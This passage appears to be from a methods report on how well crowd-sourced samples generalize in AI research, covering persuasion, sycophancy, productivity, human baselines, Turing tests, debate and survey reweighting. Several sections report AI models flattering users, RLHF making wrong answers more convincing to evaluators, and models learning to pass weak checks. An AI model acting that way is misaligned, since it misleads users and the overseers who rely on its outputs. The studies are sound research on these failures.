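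The first premise is much more useful to a researcher because, if it holds, a result from one pool also applies to other pools and to the groups within them. The second could fail as soon as a platform changes how it recruits, and even while it holds, a researcher can infer little about any particular group from the average.

### The same experiments on two samples

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, investigated which premise explains why experiments on Mechanical Turk so often match experiments on national samples. They reanalysed 27 survey experiments, with a reported 101,745 responses in total. Researchers had run each experiment with the same materials on a nationally representative American sample and on Mechanical Turk. Most tested whether a message, or a way of presenting an issue, changed people's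 social and political attitudes. The average effects were already known to be similar across the two kinds of sample.

For each experiment, Coppock and his co-authors estimated the effect in both samples separately for up to 16 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology or party. This gave 393 pairs of estimates. In 59 pairs, or 15%, the two estimates differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some of them were probably real. But no pair had significant effects in opposite directions.

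Coppock and colleagues then compared the effects within each group in the national samples with those on Mechanical Turk, across all the experiments. A slope of 1 would mean perfect correspondence. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, and 15 of the 16 were below 1, so effects may have been a little larger on Mechanical Turk. Only the slope for conservatives, 0.75, differed significantly from 1.

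This agreement fits either premise, so Coppock and colleagues compared the effects on different groups within each experiment. If a message moved women much more than men, it should do so in both samples, and the groups with the largest effects in one sample should have the largest effects in the other. If the message moved everyone about equally, the order of the groups would be due to chance and wouldn't repeat, and it mostly didn't. The groups' effects also clustered tightly around each experiment's average, and in 25 of the 27 experiments a joint test found no significant difference between the samples in how the effect varied. Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects were similar for most people, which is the first premise.

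The clustering is better evidence than the order's failure to repeat, because small groups give noisy estimates, and noise can change the order even when the groups really differ. Coppock and colleagues concede that many of the groups were small and that some of their tests had little statistical power to detect a real difference. They expect larger samples would reveal differences, but argue that differences that take such large samples to find can't be very big. Their groups were also coarse, with everyone who wasn't White in a single category, and all the experiments took place online with people living in the United States.

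The experiments were smaller than the total of 101,745 suggests. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a later list of 16 corrections, explains that several experiments often shared one survey, and that the total counts the respondents to such a survey once for each experiment. The analyses used 69,599 observations. For one experiment, the published table lists 5,243 people, but the analyses used 640. None of the corrections changes an estimate or a conclusion, but the smaller numbers are another reason not to rely on null results.

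### Looking for variation without naming groups

An effect that is the same for men and women, and for old and young, could still differ between people in ways nobody recorded. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) uses a test that can detect such differences without a list of groups. If a message moves everyone by the same amount, it shifts the distribution of answers without changing its shape. The test therefore subtracts the average effect from the answers of people who got the message, then checks whether their distribution still differs from that of people who didn't.

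Coppock examined 12 experiments, containing 40 comparisons between a treatment and a control group, in their original samples and on Mechanical Turk. The effects in the two sets of samples had a correlation of 0.85. A test for effects that vary between people found them in one of the 40 comparisons in the original samples and in eight on Mechanical Turk, where the samples were mostly larger. About two in each set would be expected by chance.

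An effect described as "similar for everyone" can also still vary considerably between people. In Coppock's simulations, when the effect had a standard deviation of 0.1 across people, an experiment with 500 people per condition detected the variation about 60% of the time. The messages typically moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. If a message moved half of people by 0.1 and the other half by 0.3, the test would miss this threefold difference about 40% of the time.

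The experiments in these collections were not chosen because anyone expected groups to react differently. Coppock cites an earlier project in which Krupnikov and Levine tested treatments that were expected to affect groups differently, and the correlation between Mechanical Turk and a sample from the polling company YouGov was only 0.41. Coppock also mentions response rates of 9% for the national samples, so people who never answer surveys could be missing from both sides of the comparison.

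Coppock and colleagues left out conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, such as two political candidates with different ages and policies. This omission matters a great deal for AI because a conjoint experiment is the closest design to a choice between two chatbot replies. The good record of the 27 experiments may not extend to this design. A message can shift supporters and opponents of a policy by the same amount even though they still disagree. But when people choose between a blunt reply and a gentle one, the effect of bluntness on their choice measures how much they like bluntness, which is an attitude. Comparisons between models are therefore more vulnerable to a skewed pool of participants than persuasion experiments are.

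### Persuasion and flattery

Four recent projects randomly assigned people to different conversations with AI:

- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues.
- Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge people to sign real petitions.
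- Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had a model take or reject the user's side in a personal conflict.
- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had a model advise people on decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share.

| Study | Participants | Main effect | Did it vary between people? |
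|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 UK adults on Prolific | Opinions moved 9.4 points out of 100 towards the model's position, on average | Yes: 15.2 points among initial opponents |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | 14,779 UK adults | Petition signing rose by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another | Yes: mostly among people who already supported the petition |
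| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 people on Prolific | People felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in an imagined conflict and 1.04 in a real one | No clear differences |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,500 people | Advice narrowed the gap between people leaning opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations | Yes: more among weekly AI users |

In the persuasion experiments, the effect varied most noticeably with people's existing opinions. Someone who already agrees with a statement at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points, so it isn't surprising that opponents moved further. Convenience samples also tend to misrepresent people's opinions, but the resulting error in the effect is small. Suppose half of the participants began as opponents. The others must then have moved by 3.6 points to give an average of 9.4. If 60% of the country were opponents, the true average would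 be 10.6, so a sample that was off by 10 percentage points in its share of opponents would misstate the effect by 1.2 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested whether models persuade better when given information about the user. In some conditions the model received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and other versions also used age, gender and politics. Personalization increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. If different kinds of people needed very different arguments, tailoring should have helped more, so the result is some evidence that the same arguments work on most people. However, the models may also have used the information poorly.

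In the petition experiments, conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the petition, but mainly increased signing among people who already did. A sample with too many supporters would therefore understate how much AI changes minds and overstate how much it gets people to act.

The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem to support the first premise. Participants who talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI hardly changed the size of these effects, and none of those traits significantly altered the effects on how people rated the model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible.

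Experiments with 800 people each are too small to establish that an effect is the same across groups. The margin of error for the difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample is twice the margin for the overall effect. In the experiment on real conflicts, flattery lowered willingness to make amends by 0.49 points, give or take about 0.27. The effects in two halves of the sample would have had to differ by more than 0.53 points to be significantly different. The effect could have been 0.75 points among men and 0.25 among women, and the difference would not have been significant. Such a difference can also exist when the average effect stays the same after an analyst controls for people's traits.

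The real-conflict experiment also excluded 881 of the 1,713 people who signed up, because they couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. This exclusion makes the sample less like the general public, but perhaps more like the people who ask a chatbot whether they were wrong.

Before people received any advice, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them which way they were leaning. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the advice and discount the flattery because they expect it. That would explain why people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did.

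### Developers who won't work without AI

In all of these experiments, people could sign up without knowing how strongly the chatbot would affect them. If people can predict the effect and care about it, they may decide whether to take part based on it, in which case the second premise fails.

The clearest case is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

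Programmers who took part had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues recognised that this might deter the people who relied on AI most. Nobody raised the issue during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for this reason.

The sample was also too small to show whether heavy users gained more. AI slowed programmers who had used the AI code editor Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't. The only programmer recorded as having more than 50 hours of practice with Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer admitted misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours. Including that person's tasks reduces the apparent gain to roughly zero.

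METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. This time many people refused to give up AI for half of their work, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers and 4% less among the new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. It considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger.

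Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Random assignment can't correct for selective submission of tasks, because it happens only after people have chosen what to submit. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks are routine and AI shortens them by 10%, while the other half suit AI well and are shortened by 70%. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving across all of them is 40%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks that suit AI, two-thirds of the submitted tasks are routine and the experiment will find a saving of 30%.

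Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more basic problem because it makes the tasks in the two conditions no longer comparable, so the estimate may be wrong even for the tasks people submitted. By contrast, fewer than 4% of people dropped out after assignment in each of the political persuasion experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues got essentially the same results when they assumed none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

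METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop programmers from withholding tasks that suit AI, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this, but would probably make more people refuse to take part.

### Familiarity and trust

METR's sample had too few enthusiastic AI users, while crowd platforms probably have too many. In the comparison from late 2024, people in Prolific's "representative" sample were more than twice as likely as those in the Ipsos sample to have talked to a robot or an AI. The 27 experiments that Coppock and colleagues reanalysed can't show whether this imbalance matters, because they divided people by characteristics such as age and party, not by their experience with AI, and their messages didn't come from a chatbot.

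Conlon and Schwardmann's result for weekly users suggests that familiarity can change an effect. Suppose advice narrows the gap by 0.30 standard deviations among people who use AI weekly and by 0.10 among everyone else. The average effect would be 0.23 in a pool where 63% use AI weekly and 0.16 in a population where 30% do. The 63% is about the share of Prolific workers in Sehgal and colleagues' survey who used ChatGPT that often. A researcher could correctly conclude from the pool that advice brings people together, but would overstate the effect in the population by two-fifths.

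The evidence for this difference isn't strong. Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.02, but they made many comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that how often people used AI changed the effect of flattery on their ratings of the model.

Trust is harder to study, because people who distrust chatbots may not volunteer to talk to one. If people who would ignore any advice from an AI refuse to join a study, the average effect in the sample will be larger than in the population. Cheng and colleagues found that attitudes to AI made no significant difference to the same ratings, but everyone in their experiments had agreed to read or discuss an AI's opinion, so the most distrustful people may have been absent. To test for this, researchers would need to recruit people without revealing that the study involves AI, or pay reluctant people enough to take part.

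### Other tasks, settings and outcomes

An effect that is the same for everyone can still change when the experiment changes. Coppock and colleagues note that the people, treatment, outcome and setting may each differ between a study and the situation it is meant to describe. In their 27 pairs, only the people differed. In the AI experiments, changes in the treatment, outcome or setting often mattered more than any difference between groups.

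Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on Prolific that asked the same questions about the conflict. When people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, flattery lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.45 points. When they discussed a conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat, flattery lowered it by 0.49 points, a third as much. A researcher who ran only the first experiment, even on a perfectly representative sample, would have overstated the effect in real conversations.

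How well a persuasion strategy works depends on the outcome measured. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared eight strategies for getting people to support and sign a petition. Telling the model to supply many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 conditions in an earlier experiment. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions, but they don't support the common practice of using opinion change to predict what people will do.

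The choice of comparison can also make two results look contradictory. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy hardened people's views of a conflict, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought opposing sides together. But Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one that told people they were wrong, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no chat at all. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic, it brought the sides together less. In both projects, people stayed closer to their first view when the AI was more sycophantic.

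AI slowed METR's programmers down more on the kinds of task they already knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn that it might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A random sample of the world's programmers would have been doing far more of that work, so changing the people in this study would also have changed the tasks.

In the political experiments, the setting may matter most. Participants on Prolific came to the survey for money, although they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes when they had to exchange only two messages with the model to be paid. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled argument about politics with a chatbot in their own time. If only one person in twenty would, an effect of 9.4 points among those people would average about half a point across the population, even if the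 chatbot would have persuaded everyone equally well.

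## How well people perform a task

The programmers in METR's experiments knew their projects well, and a newcomer would have needed much longer for the same tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave five problems from an internal software project to both its maintainers and outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR describes what AI can do by how long people need for the same task, so a problem that takes a maintainer half an hour could count as half an hour of work or as two and a half to nine hours, depending on who is timed. The models' results on the five problems were consistent with METR's other data when METR used the contractors' times, so its published figures probably correspond to the work of someone new to the code.

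Skill of this kind fits neither half of the hypothesis. Whether a program works is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, like whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But people differ in how likely they are to get the answer right, so their average score depends on who takes the test. The consensus method estimates people's competence only to find the right answers, whereas researchers who compare people with a model already have the answers and want to measure competence.

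### Human baselines

Suppose a developer needs a human baseline (people's score on the test a model takes) for finding mistakes in chatbot replies, and that graduates find 80% of the mistakes while everyone else finds 60%. If 40% of a country's adults are graduates, the average adult finds 68%. In a pool where 90% are graduates, the average is 78%. A model that finds 72% therefore beats the country's average adult but scores below the pool's average.

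Screening can have the same effect. If the developer recruits a representative sample but then uses a qualifying test that excludes two-thirds of the non-graduates and none of the graduates, the average rises from 68% to at least 73%, which is above the model's score.

Testing conditions also affect how well the same people perform. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people from Prolific two-choice questions about pictures. Participants got 67% right when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models that took the same test, 13 outscored people in the first condition and only 6 did in the second.

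People can do better than they did in the easier condition. On V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61%. The details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen without zooming in.

Readers usually can't find out how researchers obtained a human baseline. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how the developers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the model's. *SciPredict* (2026), a test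 of whether models can predict the results of experiments, gives more detail than most. In its human baseline, 74% of participants had doctorates, and the organisers matched the questions to their fields. This makes it possible to compare a model with specialists, which a baseline from Prolific workers wouldn't allow.

Researchers also have to decide what to count as the human score. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Participants succeeded on 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. Each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two people, which would make the human score 100%. A model that scored 70% would be above the first figure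 but below the other two. The 100% partly reflects how the team chose the puzzles, because it kept only those that at least two testers had solved at least in part.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the next test in the series, counts how many actions people need to complete each level of an unfamiliar game. One of its reference points combines the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level, even if different people set the records. Unlike an average, this figure tends to improve as more people play, because each new player might break a record. The official baseline is a less extreme "upper-median" result.

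A skewed sample doesn't always distort a baseline. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, experience in programming or mathematics, or anything else they reported about themselves, so a sample with too many programmers might have given the same result. However, scores varied considerably between people, and those who volunteer for 90 minutes of puzzles may be better at them than those who wouldn't. None of these projects compared different rates of pay or amounts of training, either of which could also affect scores.

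### Turing tests on students and online workers

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran five-minute tests with one pool of 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and another of 158 Prolific workers. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. For comparison, the tests included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

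The table shows how often judges mistook each system for the person.

| System | Prolific workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% |

The systems ranked in the same order among students and Prolific workers, except that two nearly tied systems swapped places. But every system fooled the Prolific workers more often, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Across all games, students correctly picked the person 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%.

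Jones and Bergen say that a system passes if judges don't pick the person significantly more often than chance. By this rule, both models passed in both pools when given a persona. Without one, they passed with Prolific workers and failed with students. The rule also makes it easier to pass in a small study. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games on Prolific, which is not significantly less than half. The same percentage of 300 games would have been significantly less.

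The students may have had an easier task. Each judge compared the machine with someone from their own pool, so students could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, whereas Prolific workers had less in common. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen identified, so shared knowledge of the campus may not be the whole explanation. Age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots didn't consistently predict accuracy in the two pools. A researcher who had tested only Prolific workers could not have predicted from their questionnaires that students would do 14 points better.

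Neither pool consisted of experts, and nobody earned a bonus for accuracy. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions. Few people did this, but AI specialists probably would, so they might detect systems that fooled both pools. In a later test with 205 Prolific workers, conversations lasted 15 minutes, and judges still mistook GPT-5 for the person in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. This suggests that the original result didn't depend on the five-minute limit, at least for judges from Prolific.

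Judges can also know a subject well but misjudge what a model can do. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to be hard to fool in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were unsure. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere between about a third and two-thirds. In 23 rounds, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only two. They wrongly believed that a chatbot couldn't imitate it. A representative sample of Finns would make the same mistake if most Finns shared that belief.

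### Judging answers that are hard to check

RLHF relies on people to notice when a model is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this harder. They hired 35 people on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check answers about long passages within three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. In two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

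These percentages would probably be lower for experts with more time. The official answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could find them. Somewhat better evaluators might also make more errors after RLHF, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators did.

But the difference must disappear if evaluators check thoroughly enough. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per program. An evaluator who ran them all would approve no incorrect programs, before or after RLHF. The students in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed weak checks, and a stronger evaluator might have caught many of them. Wen and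 colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different abilities.

One proposal for helping evaluators is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70% of the time, and model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 79% of the time.

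In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited Prolific workers to judge claims about little-known subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% in one group, while accuracy in the group with a consultant went from 51% to 49%. The exact percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to establish that final accuracy was higher with debate than with a consultant.

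None of these levels would carry over to experts, or even to the general public. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Experts would start with far fewer false beliefs, so they would have less to gain.

It is less clear whether debate would help experts at all. No experts took part, but Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, and models with similar accuracy before the debates got different results. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. If debate can help one judge and mislead another, a benefit for Prolific workers is weak evidence of a benefit for experts.

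The ranking of debate and consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Suppose judges believe a consultant 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, judges will be right 50% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, judges will be right 74% of the time, above the 58% for debate. Safety researchers may still prefer debate, because they care most about cases where the model is wrong.

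*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers' scores didn't follow the experts' on any of the four. For consistency, Krippendorff's alpha between the crowd's median scores and the experts' scores was −0.35, which is worse than chance. The small language model Gemma 3 reached 0.65. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. Such differences in how people use a scale lower alpha, so the crowdworkers may have been better at telling good summaries from bad ones than −0.35 suggests. A developer still couldn't have used their scores in place of the experts'.

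The way researchers combine human judgements can also make a model look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that this often happens when researchers compare model judges with the pooled labels of human raters who disagree. Suppose two people's scores correlate at only 0.24, similar to the reliability of a single rater in Broukhim and colleagues' study of written chatbot replies. Each person's scores would then correlate at about 0.49 with the average of a large panel, because averaging removes most of the other raters' noise. A model exactly as good as one human rater would also reach 0.49, but it would seem twice as good as people if the developer compared that figure with the 0.24 correlation between two people.

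### Whose performance matters

Some claims about skill can be supported by almost any sample. If one person solves a puzzle, people can solve it, so the claim that every puzzle in *ARC-AGI-2* is solvable doesn't require a representative sample. If freelancers catch an error in three minutes, specialists with an hour could probably catch it too. But freelancers missing an error doesn't show that specialists would miss it.

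A claim that a model performs at "human level" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans. To compare a model with the average adult, a researcher needs a broad sample that includes people who would never join Prolific. To find out whether it can do a software maintainer's job, the researcher needs maintainers working on code they know. A representative sample of adults would be useless for this, because most adults can't program. The division between shared environments and attitudes therefore leaves out measurements of task performance, for which the right sample may be a small and unusual group.

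Claims about oversight should be tested on the people who will do the overseeing, with the training, tools and time they will have at work. If a developer relies on its own engineers to catch faulty code, it should test those engineers on faulty code from the model they will supervise, since RLHF can change which mistakes are easy to miss. Claims about deception should be tested on the people a deceiver would target. Jones and Bergen's students were 21 on average and their first group of Prolific workers 39, so their results are a poor guide to how often a chatbot could convince an 80-year-old that it is a person.

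## Reweighting a sample to match a population

A developer that has collected ratings from an unrepresentative sample can sometimes correct them without collecting new ones. If it knows how the sample differs from the population, it can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Survey firms do this routinely, and in the example of the 1,000 raters who are 90% under 45, it removes the whole error.

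### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification, which makes each group count in proportion to its share of the target population. The developer sorts its raters into groups and looks up each group's share of the population, for example in a census or its own customer records. It then calculates a weight for each group:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

| Group | Share of users | Share of raters | Weight | Share calling model A's reply unsafe |
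|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 30% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 10% | 5 | 50% |

Each older rater now counts as five people and each younger one as just over half a person. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 × 50, or 40%, which is the true figure. The unweighted estimate was 32%.

Reweighting works in the example because the older raters answer like older users in general. All weighting assumes that, within each group, people in the sample answer like people outside the sample. In terms of Meng's identity, taking part must be unrelated to the answer within each group.

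Narrower groups make the assumption more believable. Graduates over 45 on Prolific probably resemble other graduates over 45 more than they resemble everyone over 45. But each extra characteristic multiplies the number of groups, and many will soon contain one rater or none. Pollsters often use raking instead, which needs only the population totals for each characteristic. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as a repeated adjustment. It adjusts the weights until the sexes are in the right proportion, then adjusts them again for education. The second step may disturb the proportions of the sexes, so raking repeats both steps until everything matches.

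### Multilevel regression and the Xbox poll

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, can handle thousands of narrow groups, called cells. It replaces each cell's raw average with a prediction from a statistical model, then weights the predictions by the size of the cells:

estimate = sum of (people in cell × predicted answer for cell) / total population

The model adds up separate adjustments for age, education and so on, so it can predict answers for older graduates in Vermont even if the sample contains only two of them. It also shrinks adjustments that are based on few people. In a simplified version, the estimate for a state is a weighted average of the state's own average, with weight n / (n + σ²/τ²), and the average for all states, which gets the remaining weight. Here n is the number of people sampled in the state, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and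 τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between states. If σ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the state's own average gets a weight of n / (n + 25). The estimate for a state with 25 respondents therefore moves halfway to the overall average, while the estimate for a state with 2,500 moves about 1% of the way.

The best-known test of reweighting, *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), polled 345,858 people on the Xbox gaming platform over the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

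The team adjusted for sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. These variables combine into 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell. The team took the cells' sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, so it could have made the same estimates before the 2012 result was known.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C. was 2.5 points. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, who are surely rare on Xbox, was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The gap was larger for some other groups, including White moderates, for whom the estimate differed from the exit poll by 7 points.

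AI developers should be careful about drawing encouragement from this result. Wang and colleagues knew how each person had voted four years earlier and how the whole country had voted, and a person's last vote predicts the next one very well. Nobody has the equivalent for a chatbot, which would be each rater's verdict on some earlier replies together with the whole population's verdict on the same replies. Their sample was also so large that the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000.

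Political characteristics also mattered for tracking change. In further work on the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) added party affiliation to a demographic adjustment. They found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little from changes of opinion. Adjusting for age and sex alone can't correct this, because a Democrat too discouraged to answer may be the same age and sex as one who still does.

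### Which characteristics to weight by

Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels in 2016. They first weighted by demographics (age, sex, race, education and region), then added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys.

| Weighting | Average error on all 24 questions | Average error on political engagement |
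|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Demographics | 7.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Demographics and political characteristics | 6.2 points | 10.6 points |

Demographic weights removed less than a tenth of the error. The best combination of characteristics and methods removed about 30%, leaving an error of 6 points. The statistical method hardly mattered, since the most elaborate procedures beat raking by at most 0.3 points.

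The political characteristics helped most with political questions and made the estimates about personal finances slightly worse. They also changed some opinion results. Support for the Affordable Care Act was 51% with demographic weights alone and 46% when the weights also included political characteristics.

For ratings of chatbots, the most useful characteristic to weight by might be experience with AI, which was more than twice as common in the late-2024 Prolific sample (64%) as in the Ipsos one (29%). A researcher who treats the Ipsos figure as the population's could give experienced people a weight of 29/64, or 0.45, and everyone else 71/36, or 1.97. How much this would reduce the nine-point gap on banning sentient AI depends on how closely experience with AI is related to views on a ban.

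Weighting on many characteristics can still leave substantial error. In its 2021 comparison, Pew Research Center weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including volunteering, religion, partisanship and how often people used the internet. After weighting, the opt-in samples still had an average error of 5.8 points. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of the main methods, concludes that weighting can reduce bias but generally doesn't eliminate it, and recommends collecting data on more characteristics that predict people's answers.

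Some of the remaining error came from people who weren't answering truthfully. Mercer and Lau (2023) report in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* that the opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. In those samples, 8% of people answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. If 10% of a population receives food stamps and 8% of respondents say "yes" to everything, the survey estimate will be about 17%, even with perfect weights.

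Weighting can make this worse. Among Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples, 19% answered "yes" that often. A researcher who gives Hispanic respondents extra weight because the sample has too few of them also gives extra weight to the careless answers.

### Copying labels before training

Most training software takes a list of labelled examples without survey weights, so Eckman and colleagues designed PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) to build the weights into the dataset. It calculates post-stratification weights for the raters, then copies the labels of under-represented raters until the dataset's mix of raters matches the population's.

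They tested it on 3,000 tweets, for which they knew what share of 12 real annotators had found each one offensive. They invented two equally common types of people. Type A was less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, by a fixed amount between 5 and 30 percentage points, and type B was more likely by the same amount. They then drew labels at random from these probabilities to make four training sets:

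| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed two to one | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed three to one | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

In the set skewed two to one, type A makes up two-thirds of the labels but half of the population, so its weight is 0.75. Type B's weight is 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR adds one copy of each type B label.

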